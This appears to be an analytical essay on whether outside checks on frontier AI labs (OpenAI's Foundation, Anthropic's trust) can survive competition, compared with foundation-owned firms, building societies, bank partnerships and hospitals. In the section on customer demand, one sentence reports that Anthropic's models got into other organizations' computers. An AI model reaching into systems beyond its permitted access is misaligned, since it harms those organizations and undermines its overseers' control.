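The OpenAI Foundation oversees the company, but almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that this is "to avoid fragmented governance". The company has a point. The 2023 board had lost touch with the staff and with Microsoft, and directors who attend both boards will know more about the business.

Overlap also makes a refusal harder. By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners who had earlier written to Bonta about the board. Nine, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If a simple majority decides, the Foundation needs six votes to replace the company's board, and at least four would have to come from directors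 who sit on that board themselves.

The law again determined the degree of independence. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment also followed the attack on Hugging Face, so public anger may have influenced the choice of a safety researcher. The two bankers OpenAI had appointed in July joined both boards.

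The agreement requires the shared directors to take yearly training on their duty to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

*OpenAI Report Card* raises the further problem that some overseers have money in OpenAI's suppliers. It reports that Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The campaigners want stricter enforcement and present the evidence to support that aim. If the holdings are as they describe, a director can have a superstakeholder's interest in growth without owning any of OpenAI.

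The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI illusory because it had never imposed its values on the company. This overlooks its failed attempt to do so in 2023. Since then, there has been no public case of the nonprofit refusing anything. Nonprofit control has survived at OpenAI largely because two state officials insisted on it, but they could not make the directors use it.

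### DeepMind and xAI

Google, which bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014, stopped a check from being created there. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure, partly modelled on those of nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. It reportedly objected that it had already invested heavily in DeepMind and was willing to keep funding it.

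This is a poor example of drift, because DeepMind never had the independence it asked for. It does support the view that whoever supplies the money and computers decides a lab's organizational form. DeepMind's staff could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's later did, but Google owned the lab outright and no attorney general had charitable assets to protect. DeepMind became one of the strongest labs in the industry, but we can't infer from its success whether its leaders were right to want a check.

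xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, the same month in which it raised $6 billion. That timing suggests that investors may have asked for the change, but there is no evidence that they did, and xAI is not known to have given a reason. Anthropic raised far more as a PBC, and OpenAI became one partly to raise money, so the status does not seem to put investors off. A simpler explanation is that dropping it was easy. xAI was not a charity, so it did not need to satisfy the officials who held up OpenAI for a year.

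### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company argued that a careful lab that stops alone does not make anyone safer if less careful labs keep going. Hart and Zingales had described the same dilemma in a market with two companies. If the first chooses the clean technology, which costs more, it loses its customers to the second, which does the damage instead. They asked whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and left the question open.

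The argument assumes that rivals will behave the same whatever Anthropic does. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team can take more precautions with less risk of falling behind when it knows that its rival is bound to take them too. If rivals believed Anthropic's pledge, it might therefore have made them somewhat more careful. But they may never have believed it, since Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy.

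That freedom means the pledge was never a check in the sense used here. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. The pledge did give the trustees and the public a standard for judging management, and the new policy made that standard easier to meet.

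A lab may also revise a rule because it has learned something. Anthropic wrote the original promise when it knew less about its models and had fewer serious competitors, and a lab that could never correct such a rule might end up following a bad one. The firms in Alchian's account also improve by trial and error. But learning and drift can produce the same amendment, and the company's stated reasons will sound sensible in both cases.

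One way to separate them is to look at a lab's revisions together. If the lab is learning, some revisions should make its work harder, as Anthropic's willingness to accept outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals would. Another way is to ask who approved a revision and what they stood to gain. The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board only in April 2026, two months after the new policy took effect, so the revision does not show what a board with that majority would have allowed.

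If the trustees of Anthropic's trust fail to act, there may be nobody outside the company who can make them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. Stockholders might sue trustees who damaged the business, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allowed a profitable risk. OpenAI's charity answers to the attorneys general of two states, but Anthropic's trust has no obvious equivalent.

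## What happened to constrained firms in other industries

Five labs with a few years of history are too little evidence to tell whether competition removes outside control. Older industries have more firms and longer records, and some of their firms operated under rules that limited what owners or managers could do. Nobody designed those rules to stop a dangerous product, so these cases are better evidence of whether an unusual organizational form can last than of whether a safety check can.

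### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. It has no owners, so no individual can take the proceeds if it sells the business. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) describes preserving the company as the foundation's most important goal, though many foundations also pay for research or charity.

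Some of the best-known constrained firms have raised capital without giving up control. The Carlsberg Foundation, which turned 150 in 2026, changed its charter in 2007 after the big brewers began buying one another. It still had to keep a majority of the votes in the brewer, but no longer a majority of the capital. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its part of a British rival, Scottish & Newcastle. The sale reduced the foundation's share of the profits but left it in control.

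Bosch, the German engineering company, separates profits from votes more sharply. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but cannot vote, while a separate trust has about 93% of the votes and almost no claim on the profits. The Bosch trust is in a similar position to Anthropic's, except that it includes former Bosch executives. The optics company Zeiss became a stock corporation in 2004, but its foundation must keep all the parent company's shares. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, note that the Zeiss foundation uses its income to meet the group's capital needs, support research and share surpluses with employees.

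The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of its capital. In 2025, after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation replaced the chair and several other directors. The foundation clearly had power over the board, but it used that power because the business was doing badly, as an ordinary owner might have done.

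### How long they survive

Famous old companies are a biased sample because they exclude the firms that failed. Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 Danish foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies. They estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10% for the others.

That comparison is biased in favor of foundation-owned firms. Founders typically hand over a company about 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that had reached the age of 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had disappeared, or about 5% a year, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones, or just over 1% a year.

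Size explains some of the remaining gap. The foundation-owned firms had 817 employees on average and the others had 38, and large firms close less often. A separate calculation held size, profitability and industry constant. It counted both closures and acquisitions as disappearances, so some of the disappearances were probably profitable sales. Among firms that had not just made a loss, the odds of disappearing in a given year were about 36% lower for foundation-owned firms, and 58% lower among large firms. Compared with family firms alone, the odds were 29% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Families often want to keep a company too, so the benefit may come from having a committed owner of any kind.

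The foundation-owned firms were also financed more cautiously. Their ratio of equity to assets was 11 percentage points higher than that of similar firms in general and 6 points higher than that of family firms. In this they resemble the survivors in Dutta and Radner's model, which keep larger reserves than a profit-maximizing firm would.

In Danish data, managers of foundation-owned firms left less often than managers of other firms in normal years, but the difference disappeared after a loss. This gives little support to Hart and Zingales's worry that boards which choose their own successors protect incompetent managers. The evidence that foundation-owned firms responded to losses in this way was weaker among large firms.

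### Were strong firms the ones given away?

Schröder and Thomsen studied 296 listed firms around the world between 2001 and 2020, comparing the profitability of 97 foundation-owned firms with that of family-owned and investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned firms' yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, as a share of assets, were 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets. Fama and Jensen's theory suggested that foundation-owned firms should do worse, because nobody on a foundation's board gains personally from higher profits.

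A founder is unlikely to set up a foundation to preserve a failing company, so foundation-owned firms may have been better from the start. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average. No founder can foresee profits that far ahead, and unusual profits normally fade within about five years.

But a company could enter the sample only if it was still listed and still controlled by a foundation in 2001 or later. Foundations that had already sold out, or whose companies had collapsed, are missing. The longer the average holding period, the more failures may have dropped out before the sample began.

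The 2008 financial crisis is a better test, because it hit firms whose owners were already in place. The foundation-owned firms lost less of their market value than matched firms did. They also seem to have cut fewer jobs, though that evidence is weaker. This suggests that foundation ownership, or the low debt that tends to come with it, helps a firm through a bad period.

Their results are less encouraging for a lab that has just listed its shares, because among foundation-owned firms, the listed ones had a return on assets 3.4 percentage points lower than the private ones and invested less. Schröder and Thomsen suspect that pressure from outside shareholders is the cause, but the firms that listed may have been different to begin with, for example because they could not pay for their own growth.

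Several foundations that own companies, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped fund this research, and Steen Thomsen is an author of both studies. He also wrote a review for the Carlsberg Foundation's anniversary, Thomsen (2026), *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, which nevertheless reports some unfavourable results. German studies of profitability have more mixed results than the Danish ones. Foundation-owned firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland increase their sales more slowly than comparable firms, but not their employment. Thomsen considers limited access to equity their main weakness, because a foundation that wants to keep control hesitates to issue new shares.

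### Why there are so few, and what taxes have to do with it

Thomsen very roughly estimates that foundations own about 4,300 independent companies worldwide, or 0.002% of all companies. He argues that the form is rare because a founder has to give away most of a fortune and may disappoint their children. Alchian's theory requires distinguishing forms that fail when tried from forms that are seldom tried, and Thomsen's explanation puts foundation ownership in the second group. In Denmark, where more founders have tried it, foundation-owned companies account for more than half of the stock market's value and more than 30% of business research and development.

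Danish founders once had a financial reason to give their companies to foundations. Taxes on wealth and inheritance were so high that much of what founders kept would go to the state, so the gift cost their families less than it seemed. Since Denmark cut those taxes, far fewer founders have chosen a foundation.

In Sweden, foundations became important controllers of large listed firms between the world wars. *The taxation of industrial foundations in Sweden* (Johansson, Stenkula and Wykman 2020) suggests that their tax exemption may have been the reason. *The Rise and Decline of Industrial Foundations as Controlling Owners* (Henrekson, Johansson and Stenkula 2020) describes how the foundations lost that advantage and how wealthy individuals replaced them as controlling owners during the 1990s. Sweden reformed its taxes in 1990–91, ended the wealth tax for controlling owners in 1997, and abolished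 inheritance and gift taxes in 2004. The form declined because these tax changes made it less valuable to rich families, not necessarily because the foundations' companies were losing to competitors.

### British building societies

A building society is a British mutual that takes in savings and lends to home buyers. Its savers and borrowers own it, and it has no outside shareholders. Banks moved into the mortgage market in the early 1980s, and Parliament responded with the Building Societies Act 1986, which let societies offer more services and let members vote to turn their society into a company.

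Members had a strong reason to vote for conversion. A society's reserves had built up over generations, and the current members received shares or cash when it converted. If a society with a million members had £1 billion in reserves, each member could gain about £1,000 from conversion and nothing from preserving the society for the next generation. Some people opened accounts at one society after another in the hope of a payout.

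Abbey National gave up its mutual status in 1989, and nine other British building societies had done the same by 2000. Six of the ten listed their shares and four sold themselves to other lenders. By early 2009 none of the six was independent. Other banks had bought Abbey National, Woolwich and Alliance & Leicester. Halifax had merged with the Bank of Scotland, and Lloyds rescued the combined group during the financial crisis. The government nationalized Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley.

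Nationwide, the largest society to stay mutual, narrowly avoided conversion in a members' vote in 1998. In 2024 it bought Virgin Money, the bank that had taken over Northern Rock's branches. Mutual ownership does not explain all of this, because the law also limited how much societies could borrow from financial markets, the kind of borrowing that ruined Northern Rock. Some smaller mutuals needed rescuing too. The large societies that converted did so because the members who voted on it stood to be paid, not because mutuals were unable to compete. Those members gained whether or not conversion was good for the lender.

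From 1997, Nationwide defended itself against conversion by requiring new members to sign over any resulting windfall to charity. They could still vote to convert, but would gain little by it.

### Investment-bank partnerships

The partners in a traditional Wall Street investment bank owned the firm, supplied its capital and bore its losses. This restrained them, because one partner's recklessness could ruin the others, but it protected their own money rather than serving a public mission. The New York Stock Exchange barred member firms from selling shares to the public until 1970, and once it relaxed the rule, the banks went public in waves. Goldman Sachs was the last of the largest banks to do so, in 1999.

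Morrison and Wilhelm (2008), in *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships*, attribute the timing to technology. They argue that partnerships are good at building skill. A partner who will one day sell her stake to younger colleagues has a reason to train them well, since their ability determines the stake's value. Computers and financial theory then took over some of the work that had depended on the partners' judgement, so the training mattered less. The same advances increased the efficient size of a bank, and a larger bank needs more capital than a few dozen partners can easily supply.

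Large investment banks abandoned the partnership even though it had advantages that clients valued, and clients did not necessarily gain from the change. *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* reports that larger, more complex banks could offer more services, but that their complexity harmed client relationships more than the extra services helped. Partnerships remain common in law and accountancy, where firms usually need much less capital.

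The stock exchange's ban also makes the earlier record misleading. None of the exchange's members had gone public by 1965, but because the exchange didn't allow it, this isn't evidence that closely held firms suited investment banking best.

### American hospitals

Constrained and unconstrained hospitals have coexisted in the United States for decades. Nonprofits run more than half of community hospitals, for-profit companies roughly a quarter, and state and local governments the rest. Patients often cannot judge the care they receive, and Hansmann thought this kind of contract failure would favour nonprofits. But nonprofit hospitals also benefit from tax exemptions, donations and cheap tax-exempt borrowing, so their survival does not show how much patients value the form.

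Nonprofit hospitals also came to need more capital than charities could raise. According to Jones's *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, sustained pressure from these hospitals led the US tax authorities to change the rules in 1998. The new rules let a charity form a joint venture with investors and share the profits, as long as the venture's structure ensured that the charity still worked for the public benefit. Nonprofit hospitals could therefore bring in private money without converting to for-profit status.

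OpenAI later used the same kind of arrangement with Microsoft. Jones thought the arrangement had failed. He believed investors will tolerate a charitable purpose only while capital is plentiful. Before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, he treated the change as nearly complete. The charity has nevertheless kept its power over the board.

### Public benefit corporations after listing

PBCs have been on the stock market for even less time than AI labs have been at the frontier. In 2017, Laureate Education, which runs universities, became the first PBC to list its shares. Veeva, a software company that was already listed, became a PBC in 2021 with the support of almost all the shareholders who voted, so investors do not always object to the status. The shoe company Allbirds listed as a PBC the same year and lost more than 90% of its market value within three years. Veeva and Allbirds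 differ in so many other ways that comparing them provides almost no evidence about PBCs.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status constrains a company less than its name suggests. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes very little public litigation over whether a PBC's directors served its purpose. Since 2020, Delaware's default rule has allowed a simple majority of the shares to end PBC status, which previously took two-thirds. If listed PBCs thrive, that will be evidence that a mild duty on directors does little damage, but not evidence about trusts or charities that can replace a board.

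### Four features compared

Four features might explain why some of these forms lasted and others did not: how much outside capital the firm needed, how easily people could change its rules, whether buyers could judge quality, and whether taxes or the law protected the form.

| Case | Need for outside capital | Changing the rules | Judging quality | Tax or legal protection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
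| Foundation-owned firms | Usually modest | Hard | Hard in some industries | Tax advantages, now smaller | Existing firms last; new ones are rarer |
| Building societies | Moderate | Members could vote to convert after 1986 | Fairly easy | No conversion before 1986 | Most of the largest converted |
| Investment-bank partnerships | Rising | Partners could choose after 1970 | Hard | Ban on public shares before 1970 | The large banks converted |
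| Nonprofit hospitals | High | Hard | Hard | Strong | Coexist with for-profit hospitals |
| Anthropic | Extremely high | Founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust | Hard for rare failures | Little | Open |
| OpenAI | Extremely high | The Foundation can give up control after notifying California | Hard for rare failures | Two state officials oversee the charity | Open |

The two forms that largely disappeared did so after a legal barrier was removed and the people who could convert the firms stood to gain from it. The two that lasted are hard to undo and have had help from the tax system. Difficulty in judging quality separates the groups less well, because investment-bank partnerships largely disappeared even though the quality of their work was hard to judge. But four cases can fit many patterns, and these features tend to occur together, so we cannot tell which matters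 most.

The labs differ most from the foundation-owned firms in how much capital they need. OpenAI's founders pledged $1 billion in 2015, and Jones cites an estimate that the company would lose about $5 billion in 2024 alone. The checked labs have protected themselves much as Carlsberg did, by separating control from ownership. Anthropic can sell any number of ordinary shares and its trust will still choose a majority of the board. Raising capital can therefore weaken the check only indirectly, through the kind of pressure that investors and suppliers put on OpenAI.

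Anthropic's rules look easier to change than those of a Danish foundation, which normally has to continue for as long as its purpose is valid. If thezvi's reading of the filing is correct, the founders and employees who could together overrule Anthropic's trust also own shares that might be worth more without it. They would be in a similar position to the members of a building society. One possible remedy, based on Nationwide's solution, is to ensure that people who can vote a check away gain nothing by doing so. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI have no shares to gain from, though they have other reasons to please the company.

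Checked labs should benefit somewhat when customers have difficulty judging quality. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned firms had an extra advantage in the life sciences, where buyers cannot easily assess a drug or a medical device. Buyers of AI models have similar trouble assessing rare failures. But drug companies need regulators' approval before they can sell a drug, and customers may trust the regulator more than the company's owner.

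Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gets much tax benefit from its structure. American law can even discourage foundation control, because it heavily penalizes private foundations that own more than about 20% of a business. OpenAI's nonprofit avoided this penalty by being a public charity rather than a private foundation. Anthropic's trust is not a charity and its stock has no claim on profits, so a founder who copied it would not get the tax savings that once encouraged Danes and Swedes to set up foundations.

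### Where the comparison fails

The most serious difference is speed of growth. The foundation-owned firms in Schröder and Thomsen's sample earned about 12% of their assets a year before interest, tax and depreciation. Even a firm that reinvested all of that could expand its assets by only about 12% a year without outside money. Anthropic's revenue has been growing many times faster. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth, which no independent frontier lab has been able to do.

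A patient owner is also less useful in a fast industry. A brewer that grows 2% a year more slowly than its rivals falls to half their size in about 35 years, which leaves time for a crisis or two in which its low debt helps. A lab that falls behind at the rates discussed earlier might have only a few years. The Danish survival figures cover decades of ordinary business, so they are poor evidence about a contest that could be over within a few generations of models.

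An industrial foundation also mostly wants its company to prosper, so its goals seldom conflict sharply with the managers', whereas Anthropic's trustees may have to refuse something that would make the company richer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research suggesting that foundation ownership works best when the directors see themselves as "virtual owners" of the company and the foundation keeps some distance from its management. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to come to see themselves this way because they serve one-year terms. Most of OpenAI's overseers also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee, so they lack distance from the company.

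*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), an earlier study by Schröder and Thomsen, provides the nearest evidence on costly commitments. Listed foundation-owned firms had better environmental and social ratings than matched firms, kept up their environmental and social activities during the financial crisis, and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. This is some reason to think that owners without a profit motive can hold a company to its promises in hard times. But a company can usually plan an emissions cut years ahead and spread the cost, whereas an AI lab's overseers may have to hold back its most valuable product while a rival is about to release its own.

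## Staff and customers who prefer a checked lab

Foundation-owned firms had decades to make up for a handicap, but a checked AI lab doesn't have that long. It might still keep up if enough people want to work for it or buy from it because of its checks.

### Niches

*The population ecology of organizations* (Hannan and Freeman, 1977) helped start a branch of sociology that studies organizations roughly as biologists study species. Hannan and Freeman treated most organizations as too inert to adapt, and so held that an industry changes mainly because some kinds of organization die out and others multiply. A kind's niche is all the combinations of resources on which it can survive and reproduce. For a checked lab, those resources include the staff and customers who value its checks.

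The sociologist Glenn Carroll used niches to explain why small firms often multiply while a few large firms come to dominate an industry. In his theory, called resource partitioning, large firms compete for the biggest group of customers, where they can spread their costs over the most sales. The weaker ones fail, and the survivors all make similar products for the middle of the market. This leaves customers with unusual tastes poorly served, so specialists can move in. American beer is his best-known example. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) reports that the country had 43 brewing firms in 1983 and more than 1,400 breweries by mid-2000. Almost all the newcomers were microbreweries. Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan (2002), in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning*, argue that dominance by large firms can improve specialists' chances of survival.

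Specialists also depend on their identity, since some drinkers want a beer from a small brewer and would refuse the same beer from a large one. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, studied how often specialist American wineries opened and closed between 1941 and 1990. The wineries did worse when they broke with the identity buyers expected, and also when large producers could take on that identity. A lab known for its checks could likewise do worse if it abandoned them or if larger labs could present themselves as checked too.

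### The break-even condition

A checked lab can keep up with its rivals if what its niche adds each year at least matches its handicap:

savings on pay + savings from lower turnover + value of better research + value of extra sales ≥ handicap

A hypothetical lab has a pay bill of $5 billion and revenue of $60 billion. Its staff like its checks enough to accept 10% less pay, which saves $0.5 billion. Its overseers delay each model, which costs 8% of revenue, or $4.8 billion. The savings on pay cover only about a tenth of that loss. Even if the entire staff worked for nothing, the $5 billion saved would barely exceed the lost revenue.

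This estimate treats every dollar of lost revenue as lost profit. A lab that sells less also spends less on computing, so if serving customers costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue, the delay reduces profit by about $2.9 billion. That is still almost six times the saving on pay.

Sales and research could close the gap more easily. Leaving aside the saving on computing, the lab would need to sell about 8% more than it otherwise would after the delay. Or, if its revenue grows tenfold a year, better researchers could close the gap by finishing each model about 12 days sooner, which means working roughly 7% faster on a model that takes six months. A small advantage in research is therefore worth much more to a lab than a large discount on salaries, but it counts toward the niche only if the researchers came or stayed because of the check.

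### Where researchers go

The best evidence on staff comes from two firms that track careers through public information. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of each lab's recruits who were still there after two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Zeki Data followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, with information compiled in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reports Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

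| Lab | Outside check | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Nolan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | None known | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | None known | 64% | 3 |

Meta's retention figure covers the whole company, and SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures is for the third quarter of 2026, while the other three are for 2025.

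If checks kept people in their jobs, the two checked labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, should both have high retention. Anthropic does, but DeepMind, which is not a checked lab, is only two points behind it, and OpenAI is well below both.

The ratios of arrivals to departures put the two checked labs on top, but they depend on growth as well as retention. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year. If one grows by 150% and the other by 27%, the first hires 16 people for every person who leaves and the second about four. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If Anthropic and OpenAI grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic's departures that year equaled about 7% of its research staff at the start of the year, and OpenAI's about 21%. So Anthropic probably keeps researchers unusually well, but an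 outside check can't explain its lead over OpenAI, which has one too.

Moves between labs also favour Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. If these ratios compare the numbers of people who moved, the size of the labs explains part of them. A lab with four times as many engineers would lose four times as many to its rival even if the two were equally attractive. In Zeki's more recent data, 25% of the people who left DeepMind within a year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has no known outside check, yet it attracted 50% more of them than OpenAI did.

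### Check, mission, colleagues or equity

The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board only in April 2026, so the recruits in SignalFire's sample cannot have chosen the company for a check that was already working. The promise of a trust may have attracted some of them. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, the freedom it gives researchers, and engineers' fondness for Claude. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and ideology.

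The mission and the colleagues are particularly hard to separate as reasons for joining. Nolan (2026) explains in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people who worry about AI safety. A researcher who joined in 2022 to work with people who shared her fears was choosing both the mission and the colleagues, and might have joined even if the company had never planned a trust.

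There is some evidence that staff will turn down higher pay. When Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to researchers in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them and said that his employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. That is Amodei's own account of his company, and the employees may not have given up much, because they owned shares that were rising quickly in value.

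Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the offer price of $83, they were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars. The share-tracking company Hill.com estimates that 96% of the staff hold more than $1 million each. Its founder, Andrew Benson, thinks people stayed because they knew what leaving would cost them (quoted in Romanian by Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*). Equity alone could therefore explain Anthropic's retention, but it doesn't explain why people joined in 2021, when nobody could have known how valuable the shares would become.

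The retention figure also covers few of the people who work at Anthropic now. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four-fifths joined after 2024. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there about nine months (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026)). Amodei has reportedly worried that newcomers come for the money. The company is said to ask candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety and the stock fell to zero. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* mentions one anonymous candidate who admitted that they wouldn't be happy, but candidates who want the job have a reason to answer differently.

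Even if the check fully explained Anthropic's retention, better retention would not make up for a large handicap. Keeping 80% of recruits for two years means losing about 11% a year, and keeping 67% means losing about 18%. If replacing an employee costs a year's pay, the invented lab would save about $0.4 billion a year by moving from OpenAI's rate to Anthropic's. Replacing an employee would have to cost about 11 years' pay for retention alone to close the remaining gap of $4.3 billion. That may be true of a few researchers whose departure would set back a whole project, but hardly of the average employee.

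The listing may help to separate these motives. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell more in stages. If most of them stay after selling, equity will be a weaker explanation for why they stay. Departures will also become more informative, because people with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle.

### What customers choose

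Amodei argues that safety pays because businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Businesses may want this, but a founder-controlled lab can also sell them a controllable model. A checked lab has an advantage only if its overseers make the model safer or make buyers more confident that it will stay safe.

Demand for Claude is strong. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. To learn whether the trust contributed to that demand, we would need to see which lab customers choose when one has the better model and another has the better governance.

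Model versions less than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s S-1* by OnlyCFO. This is weak evidence that customers would leave for a competitor with a newer model, because the figure would be the same if loyal customers upgraded from one Claude model to the next.

The slowdown in the third quarter is more informative. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter but by less than 50% in the third. In thezvi's view, this was probably because several of Anthropic's models disappointed users just as OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's trust and mission were the same in both quarters, so if he is right, customers were responding mainly to the models. He also mentions seasonal effects and problems with how one model, Fable, retained customers' data. Some buyers may also have held back because they trusted Anthropic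 less after it disclosed that summer that its models had got into other organizations' computers.

Customers also care about price. At Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (which anyone can download) handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Developers evidently moved a lot of work to cheaper models but paid a good deal more to use Claude for the rest, because of its quality, their trust in it, or both. *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the research firm Forrester, advises business customers to resist long contracts and watch their costs, and notes that some had already cut back because of the expense.

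A general preference for checked labs would not help Anthropic against OpenAI, its closest rival, because a buyer who insists on an outside overseer can choose either one. OpenAI now earns most of its revenue from businesses, its president Greg Brockman said in November (The Standard, 2026).

A few large customers could affect whether the trust keeps its power over the board, because Anthropic's five biggest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them added a contract clause letting it leave if the trust lost that power, that would be direct evidence that a customer values the check. The clause would also protect the check, because removing the trust's power would then cost the company sales. The same few customers could weaken the trust if they found its delays inconvenient.

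### When staff and rivals work against a check

Staff who like a check in general may still fight it when it threatens their leader or their shares, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Anthropic's employees now have much more money at stake. If the trustees' refusal of a release lowered the share price by 2%, employees would lose nearly $5 billion on paper, ten times what the invented lab saves when its staff accept less pay.

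Anthropic's rules partly guard against this. Employees' votes on overruling the trust depend almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. This resembles the British building society Nationwide's defence against conversion, because employees gain nothing when shares they have given away rise in value. However, the company matches pledges only up to half of an employee's vested shares, or a quarter for people who joined after 17 May 2024 (Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*). Many employees will therefore keep most of their shares, and their charities would also get more if the price rose.

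A founder-controlled rival can outbid a checked lab for the leading researchers whose loss would hurt it most, without having to win over the entire staff. Offering 100 of them an extra $5 million a year each would cost $0.5 billion a year, as much as the invented lab saves on its whole pay bill. A company with a large advertising business can afford that. But higher pay doesn't always keep people. Axios reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

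Rivals can also adopt similar checks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. If this works, Anthropic will stand out less to staff and customers who prefer a checked lab, but its competitive disadvantage will also shrink because its rivals will bear the same costs.

Formal outside control is harder to copy than a reputation for caution, so a lab can build a more durable niche on it, provided that staff and customers can tell the difference. A rival can hire a safety team and invite outside evaluators within months, but to adopt formal outside control, a founder with most of the votes would have to give up the power to overrule everyone else.

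### A niche large enough for frontier training

A microbrewery can survive on a few thousand loyal customers, but a frontier lab has far higher fixed costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, the parent of its rival xAI, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, or more than half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If customers who bought Claude because of the trust provided a tenth of that revenue, their spending would cover a little over two months of this one contract each year.

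Carroll and Kovács, in *Niche width and scale in organizational competition*, modelled markets in which firms benefit from both focus and size. When both effects are strong, a firm has to be either focused or large to survive. A checked lab that stays at the frontier must be large, so it has to win most of its business for ordinary reasons, such as quality and price. Customers who prefer a checked lab can only add to that business. The lab could instead become a specialist that doesn't train frontier models, such as one that sells safety tests to other labs. The company might then do well, but there would be one fewer checked lab at the frontier.

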